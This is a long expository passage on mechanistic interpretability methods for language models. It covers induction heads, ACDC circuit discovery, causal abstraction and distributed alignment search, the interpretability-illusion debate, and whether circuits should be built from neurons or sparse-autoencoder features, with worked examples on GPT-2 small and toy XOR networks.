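Suppose the text is "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" and the model splits the surname into "Durs" and "ley". At the position of "ley", the previous token head records that "Durs" came just before. When "Durs" appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the logit of the token there, "ley".

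The weights show whether two heads work together like this. Let $\mathbf{e}_a$ be the embedding of token $a$, let $W_{QK}$ be the matrix a head uses to compare queries with keys, and let $W_{OV}$ be the matrix that determines what it writes when it attends to something. The previous token head writes $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\mathbf{e}_b$ at the position after token $b$. If the induction head uses this as its key while the current token is $a$, the attention score contains the term

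$$\mathbf{e}_a^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, \mathbf{e}_b$$

Computing this number for every pair of tokens gives a table. If the largest entries lie on the diagonal, where $a = b$, the head attends to whatever followed the current token last time. A second table has entries $\mathbf{u}_c^\top W_{OV}^{\text{ind}}\,\mathbf{e}_d$, where $\mathbf{u}_c$ is the row of the unembedding for token $c$. Each entry is the amount by which attending to token $d$ raises the logit of token $c$, so a large diagonal means that the head copies the token it attends to.

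Both tables connect tokens to tokens, the exception that Olah allowed, so a researcher can read them without describing any neuron or learned feature. The method takes the matrices one head at a time, so it assumes that a head is a sensible unit. It also requires that no MLP sit in between, because a nonlinear function would break the chain of matrices. In GPT-2 small, which has MLPs, Wang and colleagues identified induction heads mainly by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens and did not carry out the fuller analysis of weights.

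Later work found differences between heads that had seemed to do the same thing. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. One responded strongly when a single token matched. The other mostly needed two or more matching tokens in a row, so it continued "A B C … A B" with "C" but did little after "A" alone. When the researchers changed one of the matching tokens in real examples of these longer matches, the second head's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the first head's stayed at 0.43. They note that an earlier study of a two-layer transformer without MLPs had found the longer kind of matching in both of its induction heads. A table that compares one token with one other token wouldn't show this longer matching.

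### Sixty-eight edges

Wang and colleagues' search took a lot of manual patching. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC). One of their tests was the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or a higher number. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found a circuit for this task by hand.

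ACDC begins with the whole graph of units and connections, $G$, and works backwards from the output. For each edge, it replaces the signal that the edge carries with the signal from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the full model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If $H$ is what remains of the graph so far, ACDC permanently deletes the edge $e$ when

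$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

On the greater-than task, the ACDC algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in the manual circuit. The algorithm had no description of what any unit did, and none of numbers or years. This is the clearest evidence that researchers can locate a circuit before they understand its units.

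The result depends on several choices, however, including the order in which ACDC tests edges and the method of corruption. Suppose two edges carry the same signal and either is enough. ACDC removes the first one it tests, because deleting it makes no difference, and must then keep the second. If it had tested them in the other order, it would have kept the other edge. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order affected the outcome. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros but did poorly when it used corrupted inputs.

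ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers. When the metric is the logit difference, removing a head that lowers the correct name's logit improves the score, so ACDC tends to remove it. With KL divergence as the metric, ACDC found these heads only at very low thresholds. The reference circuits used to judge ACDC were also imperfect, since researchers had compiled them by hand and had often reported gaps. The circuit for the indirect-object task contains 1,041 edges, and Conmy and colleagues thought such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

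The researcher has to choose the units before ACDC begins its search. In the manual circuit for the greater-than task, the comparison of years is attributed to late MLP layers. Each of these layers contains thousands of neurons, so an edge into one of these layers shows roughly where the comparison happens but not how. The researcher also has to do the fourth step, describing the units that remain after the search.

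### The word "and"

The strongest test of the indirect-object account came from researchers who used smaller units. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, one identifying the repeated name and the other indicating where it first appeared. They separated the signals by patching in outputs from altered sentences. Let $s_{\text{pos}}$ be 1 when the position signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed, and let $s_{\text{tok}}$ be 1, 0 or −1 when the name signal is intact, random or reversed. The logit difference was then roughly

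$$2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{tok}}$$

with an average error of 7% of the original difference. So position mattered more than twice as much as the name. But the team didn't know how the network represents position. They suspected that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", partly because adding words at the start of the sentence, which leaves that distance unchanged, had no effect.

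Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and looked at layer 5, which contains induction heads from the circuit. They removed one learned feature at a time and found three whose removal noticeably reduced the logit difference. All three responded to repeated words that had earlier stood just before or just after "and". This suggested that the signal encodes whether the repeated name came before or after the "and" in "Mary and John", rather than distance.

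They tested the idea without using the autoencoders. First they changed the names, added filler at the start and added more filler between the two occurrences of "John", but kept the name on the same side of "and". Patching in the attention outputs from these very different sentences preserved 93% of the logit difference. Then they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the patch preserved 43%. (In both cases the baseline was the result of setting these outputs to zero.)

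The first result rules out distance as the main signal. The second shows that "and" matters, but 43% is well above zero, so either some of the signal has another source or the model treats "alongside" partly like "and". Kissane and colleagues' description is clearly better than the earlier one, though probably incomplete.

The earlier description went wrong because its test could not distinguish between two hypotheses. Adding words at the start of a sentence changes neither the distance between the two occurrences of "John" nor which side of "and" "John" is on. Nobody had thought of the second hypothesis until learned features suggested it. The circuit also helped, because it showed Kissane and colleagues which layers and token position to examine.

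They also questioned whether heads are the right units. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they read the ten learned features most closely tied to it and found only 14 heads whose features all seemed related. This suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. The estimate is rough because it relies on human judgement of a small sample of features, but the researchers confirmed one case by ablation. That head copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps to predict the strings of characters at the end of web links. Wang and colleagues had classed it as one of eight backup name movers. That label describes what the head does on one task when other heads are missing, and it would be a poor description of the head in general.

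The negative name movers had a similar history. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads let the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. In 2023 McDougall and colleagues offered a more specific account, copy suppression, in which such a head lowers the logit of a word that the model would otherwise tend to copy from earlier in the text. This can prevent a mistaken repetition in ordinary text, but on the indirect-object task that word is nearly always the right one, so the head appears to work against the answer. Kissane and colleagues also found learned features related to copy suppression in the same model. The circuit search had correctly identified the heads and the direction of their effect, but researchers couldn't learn what the heads were for from a task with only one kind of correct answer.

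### Do other examples give the same circuit?

A circuit found with one set of prompts may depend partly on those particular prompts. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which one automated method found markedly different circuits when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. The paper proposes a way to keep only the parts of a circuit that don't depend on a few examples.

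Their method deletes each example with a fixed probability $p$, runs an existing circuit search on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a unit or edge if the search selects it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of runs (allowing for sampling error) and makes no decision about parts with mixed results. The researchers then prove, with 99.9% confidence, that each decision would stay the same after up to $r$ examples had been added, removed or replaced, where

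$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With the values they used for images, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this gives $\log 0.55 / \log 0.6 \approx 1.17$, so the guarantee covers a single changed example. Deleting 90% of the examples each time would extend the guarantee to five changed examples, but would leave the underlying search with much less data.

The method produced smaller circuits for GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, the ordinary search needed 30% of the edges to reach full accuracy and the certified circuit needed 12.9%. On greater-than, the figures were 4% and 1%. This suggests that many of the edges in an ordinary circuit depend on which examples the researcher happened to include. (The researchers tuned the settings for each language task and reported the best, which may flatter the comparison.)

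The guarantee doesn't settle the question about paraphrase, however, because rewording a whole set of prompts replaces every example, and the largest guarantee that Anani and colleagues report covers 59 changes. The guarantee also concerns only whether the search would select the same parts, so a part can pass while its role remains unknown.

Makou and colleagues asked whether different circuits must mean different mechanisms. They extracted 75 circuits from a model doing a copying task. The model sees five tokens, a target, ten filler tokens and the same five tokens again, and must then produce the target. They used words from four frequency bands in the training text, plus a mixed set, and ran ACDC three times on each.

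The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but so did circuits from repeated runs on words from the same band. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three runs. These circuits nevertheless performed equally well on one another's test data. Edges that ACDC selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands almost as much as on their own. In every model except the smallest, the edges found for at least three of the five sets of words were enough to achieve nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

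That shared part contains the familiar induction mechanism. Previous token heads were unusually common in it, and in the largest model it included all 25 heads that showed the attention pattern of an induction head. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised pair. In six models where the rules relied on different components, the same analysis found two different circuits that also behaved differently.

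These results make it hard to infer much from an individual edge in a single ACDC run. The evidence for the shared mechanism looks stronger, at least for copying and for subject-verb agreement, the task on which Makou and colleagues partly repeated the study. Researchers who exhaustively searched very small networks have found many circuits that fit the same behaviour perfectly, so the problem isn't limited to ACDC.

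Makou and colleagues didn't test whether the features inside a component differ between conditions, but they cite some evidence that this can happen. In a 2026 study of the indirect-object task by Franco and others, the same name mover received quite different internal signals for different sentence templates but kept its general role. So two circuits can share a mechanism even if their edges differ, and a single circuit diagram can leave out differences in the signals that pass along its edges.

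### From a list of heads to an explanation

Zheng, He and colleagues (2027), in *S³martCirc*, argue against locating parts first and interpreting them afterwards. They reason that a part is important because of what it does, and that what it does depends on its contribution to the task, so researchers should locate and interpret parts at the same time. For every attention head and neuron, their method trains the probabilities that the unit is unimportant, that it passes information along, and that it transforms information. It distinguishes passing along from transforming by measuring how much the unit changes the similarities between the vectors for different tokens.

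On a task in which GPT-2 completes three-letter acronyms, removing the circuit found this way reduced accuracy by 97.5%. Removing the circuit found by ordinary activation patching, the best of the other methods, reduced it by 54.7% on average, with large differences between three runs. The comparison doesn't by itself show that using roles caused the larger drop, because the methods also optimise different things. Although the method was designed as an alternative to the two-stage order, its training has to begin with a warm-up phase that looks only for important units, because roles assigned at the start are unreliable.

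Its two roles are also too coarse to explain much. Zheng and colleagues classify name movers as units that transform information, although Wang and colleagues showed with a test that name movers copy the names they attend to. A reader could not infer from either "transform" or "copy" that the model avoids repeated names.

Wang and colleagues' own description is specific enough to base a prediction on. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands something over, so that both names appeared twice. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledged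 that someone could have found such examples without knowing about the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account didn't cover.

Someone with only the list of 26 heads could have predicted that these heads would preserve most of the logit difference on sentences like those already tested. But they would have had no reason to expect a second "Mary" to cause trouble or to suspect that the word "and" matters. Those predictions require claims about what the heads do and what they send to one another, and Wang and colleagues got one of those claims wrong even though they had found the right heads.

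## Can one start from a hypothesis about the whole algorithm?

Wang and colleagues worked out their account of the indirect-object task one class of heads at a time. Researchers can also write down an algorithm before looking inside the network, then search for where the network computes the algorithm's intermediate steps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this order "what-then-where" and the circuit-first order "where-then-what".

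Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) explain in *Causal Abstraction* why someone might work this way. In one sense people already know every causal fact about a network, because they can list its weights and compute its activations, but that doesn't help them understand it. A simple algorithm for the same task is often easy to write down. It is harder to tell whether that algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network or just a plausible account that gives the same answers.

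Causal abstraction is a theory of when one system is a faithful simplification of another. It treats the algorithm and the network as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from the others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. Suppose a map translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same state as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. In a strict version of the theory, each variable of the algorithm also has its own group of neurons, and the groups don't overlap.

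Researchers can't try every intervention on a real network, so they mostly use values that the network produces on other inputs. In an interchange intervention, the system runs on a base input while one variable is set to the value it has on a source input. In the network, this is activation patching. Doing the same intervention on the algorithm gives the output that each patched run should produce.

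Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often the two sides agree. Write $A(b; V \leftarrow s)$ for the algorithm's output on base $b$ when variable $V$ has its value from source $s$, and $M(b; H \leftarrow s)$ for the network's output when the part $H$ has its activation from $s$. With $n$ possible inputs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\big[A(b; V \leftarrow s) = M(b; H \leftarrow s)\big]$$

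where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. When there are too many inputs to try every pair, researchers use a sample.

### An interchange by hand

The exclusive-or function, XOR, is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it computes $P$ ("A or B") and $Q$ ("A and B"), and outputs 1 when $P$ is 1 and $Q$ is 0. Consider a network with two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

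which answers 1 if $y$ is greater than 0.5.

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | $P$ | $Q$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hypothesis is that $h_1$ carries $P$ and $h_2$ carries $Q$. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping $Q$ in the algorithm leaves $P$ at 1 and changes $Q$ to 1, so the answer changes from 1 to 0. In the network, $h_1$ stays at 1 and $h_2$ becomes 1, so $y$ is −1 and the answer also changes to 0. The algorithm and the network agree for all 16 pairs of base and source, whether $P$ or $Q$ is swapped, so the IIA is 1 for both variables.

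A wrong location scores worse. If someone claimed that $h_2$ carries $P$, only 6 of the 16 pairs would agree, for an IIA of 0.375.

The test can also reject a wrong algorithm. Suppose we propose that the network copies A into a variable $V$ and then checks whether $V$ differs from B. This algorithm gives the right answer on every input. But with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the swap sets $V$ to 1 while B is 1, so the algorithm outputs 0. The network's hidden neurons hold (1, 0) on both inputs, so swapping any part of them leaves the network's output at 1.

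### Learning which directions carry a variable

In that example each variable had its own neuron. Suppose another layer rotated the two values by 45 degrees, so that its neurons held $(h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Each neuron would then mix $P$ with $Q$, but the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ would still carry exactly $h_1$. A researcher can swap the activation along one direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 and leave everything at right angles to it alone:

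$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one or more directions for each variable in an algorithm. The researcher chooses the algorithm, a layer, and the number of directions each variable may occupy. DAS then rotates the layer's activations, replaces the chosen coordinates with those from the source run, rotates back, and lets the network finish. The algorithm supplies the correct answer for each of these runs, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation (but not the network) to make the network's outputs match those answers. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that the search hasn't used.

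DAS can find structure that patching single neurons would miss. One test task gives four items and asks whether comparing the first two for equality gives the same result as comparing the last two. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, recall that DAS found a small network carrying out the intuitive step-by-step computation exactly, but only along directions that combine several neurons.

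This reverses the recipe from Olah's talk. Researchers first describe a variable, such as "A or B", and then search for the part of the network that carries it. They don't have to inspect any neurons beforehand, but they do have to think of the right algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues note that researchers have no systematic way to choose candidates.

### Eighty-five circuits for one XOR

If several algorithms pass the test on the same network, passing is weak evidence for any one of them. Méloux and colleagues examined this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried both the circuit-first and the algorithm-first order on it.

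For the circuit-first order, they tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit layer by layer, looking for logic gates that fit each neuron's activations. A gate fits if some threshold separates the activations that should count as 1 from those that should count as 0. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

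To test the algorithm-first order, they took two candidate formulas for XOR and tried to match the intermediate steps of each to every possible group of neurons. Both formulas fitted with an IIA of 1, and together they had 159 perfect placements, not counting those that a broader placement already covered.

They repeated the searches on other networks. The entries for hidden layers of two and five neurons are medians over many networks they trained on various logic gates.

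| Network | Circuit-first | Algorithm-first |
|---|---|---|
| Main XOR example | 85 circuits, 45,543 interpretations | 2 formulas tested, both fit, 159 placements |
| Another XOR network of the same size | 59 circuits, 114,230 interpretations | 56 formulas tested, 4 fit, 12 placements |
| Hidden layers of two neurons | 38 interpretations | 8 placements |
| Hidden layers of five neurons | 910,000 interpretations | 3,700 placements |

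In the experiment on size, no network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The experiment's circuit-first counts are too low because Méloux and colleagues had to skip the larger circuits.

The totals make the disagreement look worse than it is. For one circuit in the second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. Two of them assign identical gates to every neuron except the last. In one, the output neuron fires whenever the first neuron feeding it is off, while in the other, the second must also be on. These interpretations differ only when both feeding neurons are off, which never happens on an ordinary input. An experimenter could distinguish them by forcing both neurons off.

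Similarly, two of the four formulas that fitted this network are "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". These are the same function of the same two intermediate facts, and the search placed them on the same neurons with the labels for 0 and 1 reversed. A reader might fairly call them one explanation written in two ways. The other two formulas add redundant steps to these. The interchange test eliminated the remaining 52 of the 56 formulas, so it was still useful.

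The disagreement about location is harder to explain away. In the same network, "A or B" could be assigned to either of two neurons with a perfect score. To edit that step, an engineer would need to know whether the network uses one neuron, the other, or both.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Larger models have to handle many more inputs and tasks, which may rule out some rival explanations, but they also have far more places where each step could happen.

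### Any algorithm in any network

The rotation in DAS assumes that each variable lies along straight directions, which the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and allows any reversible map, called an alignment map, from a layer's activations to a new set of coordinates. The paper proves that, if five conditions hold, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it.

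1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every input produces a different activation in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because different inputs produce different activations. A complicated enough map can therefore recover the input from the activation and calculate the value of the algorithm's variable. After a swap, the map can send the new combination of values to an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer. The map itself can thus carry out the algorithm's computation, and the network only needs to have distinct activations for different inputs and an activation that leads to each answer.

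The hand-built XOR network above breaks the second condition because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden values, so no map could have made the "copy A" proposal fit. Large networks rarely give different inputs exactly the same hidden values. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost surely meet the condition before training.

A map that exists in theory might still be impossible to find, so the researchers tried to learn maps in practice. They compared three kinds on a network with three layers of 16 neurons, trained on the two-comparisons task. The first kind left the neurons as they were, the second allowed rotations, and the third was a reversible neural network. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer for the algorithms that compute the comparisons, which would suggest that the comparisons are no longer available there. With the reversible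 neural network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even before the three-layer network was trained, the most complex map reached more than 80% for one of the algorithms.

They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the indirect-object task. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the sentence follows the order A, B, A or the order A, B, B. The complex map reached 100% IIA on models with random weights. It also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, which started to learn the task around training step 3,000, the complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training. The rotation's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

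Two results count against reading "any algorithm" too literally. A third algorithm for the comparison task, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step, scored about 50% under all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small to find the solution. More importantly, the map for the indirect-object task failed on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training. It had learned something about particular names, which a researcher could detect by testing on new ones.

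Testing on new material is therefore a practical safeguard, but researchers still need another way to decide which kind of map to start with. That choice determines what can count as a unit. If the map leaves the neurons as they are, only groups of neurons can carry a variable. If it allows rotations, directions can carry one too, and if it allows any transformation, so can a region of activation space with no simple shape. Without some limit on the map, a high IIA is weak evidence about how the network works. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear assumption because the rotation's score followed the model's learning, but they admit they can't justify this formally.

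An older debate about probes had stalled in a similar way. Researchers used to train these small classifiers to read a property from a network's activations, and argued about how powerful a probe could be before it learned the property on its own instead. They proposed several ways to penalise complicated probes but never agreed on one.

### A direction that is normally silent

Even straight directions can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden neurons that copies its input $x$ to its output:

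$$\mathbf{h} = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero.

With a base of 1 and a source of 5, patching the third neuron changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the two neurons that do nothing, has the same effect. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5), so the formula gives (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch reads the difference from a neuron that can't affect the output and writes part of it to a neuron that can, which opens a path that the network never uses by itself.

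Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search the MLP of layer 8, and the residual stream just after it, for a direction that records which of the two names comes first. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference disappeared and a negative number means it grew.

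| What the patch replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

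The disconnected part is the component that the layer's output weights map to zero, for the MLP, or the component that has no effect on the three name movers' queries, for the residual stream. Removing this part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP but little of the effect in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. They found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

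Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the same check to the third neuron of the three-neuron network and found that it would wrongly reject this neuron, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of the third neuron's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

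However, their calculation leaves the vector shorter than length 1. When it is scaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it gives 5 again. The check still fails in this network, because the misleading direction also gives 5 after scaling. The output is a single number, so every direction that can affect it has the same remainder. In GPT-2, the MLP writes 768 numbers to the residual stream, and the remainders differ. The counterexample shows that the check can fail in a tiny network, but it provides little evidence about the results in the table.

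Wu and colleagues also argued that a search has failed if the direction it finds changes only 4.2% of answers. Some of them had reported IIA of around 85% in an earlier study of a larger model, Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They wrote that several components usually contribute to a signal, so one that consistently removes about half of the preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer.

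The two groups largely agree about what the patches do. Wu and colleagues think they reveal how the network represents information, because activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-neuron network, since rotating the hidden layer would make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, so calling the patches illusory depends partly on treating the MLP as a separate unit.

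The −8% is the strongest evidence in the table. If the MLP normally passed on which name came first, replacing its whole activation should have weakened the model's preference, and it didn't. The layer might contain two such signals that cancel each other, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. The MLP direction can be used to push the model weakly towards the other name, but it probably doesn't explain what the model does without intervention.

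### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same network. If an explanation predicts what the network will do and lets people control it, they may not care that another would work equally well. Physicists accept a similar situation in mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different quantities but make identical predictions. On this view, Makelov and Wu were pursuing different goals, and recognizing this settles their dispute.

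This reply works best when the rival explanations give the same predictions for everything their users will do with the network. The two interpretations of the XOR output neuron predict the same output on all ordinary inputs, so either will do for that purpose. Their predictions differ when both neurons feeding it are off, which might happen if an engineer edits the network. Safety claims usually cover unfamiliar conditions too, where explanations that match on the tested inputs can differ.

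Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers state which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. If patching a layer makes a model refuse a request, researchers may conclude that intervening there changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that it will hold against new attempts to get round it. This lets researchers make precise claims without showing that only one explanation fits, but it gives no basis for preferring one of the remaining explanations.

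Preferring the simplest explanation helps only a little. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They put more hope in combining several kinds of evidence.

Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction shows how that can work. DAS found it using only the model's outputs. The researchers then used the name movers' attention to calculate the direction that would most strongly shift these heads from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for unrelated directions. Activations along the DAS direction clearly separated the two orders of names, and the S-inhibition heads, the known source of this signal, wrote to it. The direction also worked on new names, places and sentence templates.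 A false match could pass one of these tests by luck, but probably not all of them.

Much of this evidence came from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already found. Makelov and colleagues knew from it which layer to search, which heads should write the signal and which should read it. Starting from the algorithm worked best where circuit-first work had already narrowed the possibilities.

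It also required a decision about units, since DAS could search only for linear directions in one chosen place. The hypothesis supplied a description of those directions, "which name comes first", so nobody had to describe them in advance. That description may still be wrong. Swapping the names also changes which one comes before "and", the cue that Kissane and colleagues later identified, so the same direction would have scored equally well under either description.

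## Should circuits be built from neurons or from learned features?

Like DAS, a circuit-tracing method needs a choice of units before it can start, because it scores nodes and the edges between them. One MLP layer of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B could be treated as a single node, as 14,336 neurons, or as tens of thousands of learned features. The layer computes the same output in every case, but the circuits would differ in their size, their edges and how easily a person could read them.

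Most of this table follows the assessment of the usual candidates in Mueller and colleagues' survey. The last row covers transcoders, small networks trained to imitate an MLP block using a few features at a time.

| Unit | What researchers need to find it | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer or MLP block | Nothing extra | There are few, so slow methods are affordable | Each does many jobs, so it explains little |
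| Attention head | Nothing extra | Moves information between tokens | Usually does several jobs, and other heads may compensate when it is gone |
| Neuron | Nothing extra | A single number, and one can test them all | Often polysemantic |
| Subspace from a search such as DAS | A hypothesis and labelled examples | Can hold a variable spread over many neurons | Finds only what someone thought to look for |
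| SAE feature | A trained autoencoder | Needs no hypothesis, and is often easier to describe | Leaves an error, and may need retraining if the model changes |
| Transcoder feature | A trained transcoder | Connects directly to features in other layers | Leaves an error, and may compute differently from the MLP it imitates |

They recommend choosing the unit of analysis to suit the purpose. Heads or layers may be enough for someone who only wants to know where a behaviour happens, and subspaces suit someone with a definite hypothesis to check. For someone who wants to explain a behaviour but has no hypothesis, they suggest starting with learned features. Their example of a mistaken hypothesis concerns a network trained on the board game Othello. Li and others assumed in 2023 that it represents black and white pieces, but Nanda and others later found that it represents "my pieces" and "my opponent's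 pieces", labels that switch at every turn.

(Newer proposals define units through the network's parameters, or train networks with very few weights so that the ordinary units are simpler.)

### What an autoencoder leaves out

The sum of learned features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces usually falls short of the activation $\mathbf{x}$, so the full equation has an error term:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

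Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a unit vector in a feature's direction, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector. Training penalises the size of the error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given input. Marks and colleagues gave each autoencoder 64 times as many features as $\mathbf{x}$ has coordinates.

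In their autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance of the activations. Even a small share can matter, because variance measures how much an activation changes from input to input, and later layers may depend heavily on something that changes only a little. The error is also hard to interpret, because it is a vector that can point in a different direction on every input. A circuit that leaves it out describes a slightly different network from the original model.

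Marks and colleagues therefore kept the errors as nodes of their own, alongside the features. With so many nodes they couldn't patch each one separately, so they estimated the effects. The simplest estimate is attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a node's activation by the gradient, meaning the rate at which the metric $m$ changes with that activation:

$$\text{effect of } a \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

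The researchers estimated every node's effect at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. They kept the nodes whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold and then did the same for edges.

On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes in a feature circuit accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Both figures leave out the earliest layers, which mostly handle specific words. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors features, because an error node contains an entire vector while a neuron is a single number. Performance fell sharply when they removed the error nodes in the residual stream, and fell less when they removed those for attention and MLP outputs.

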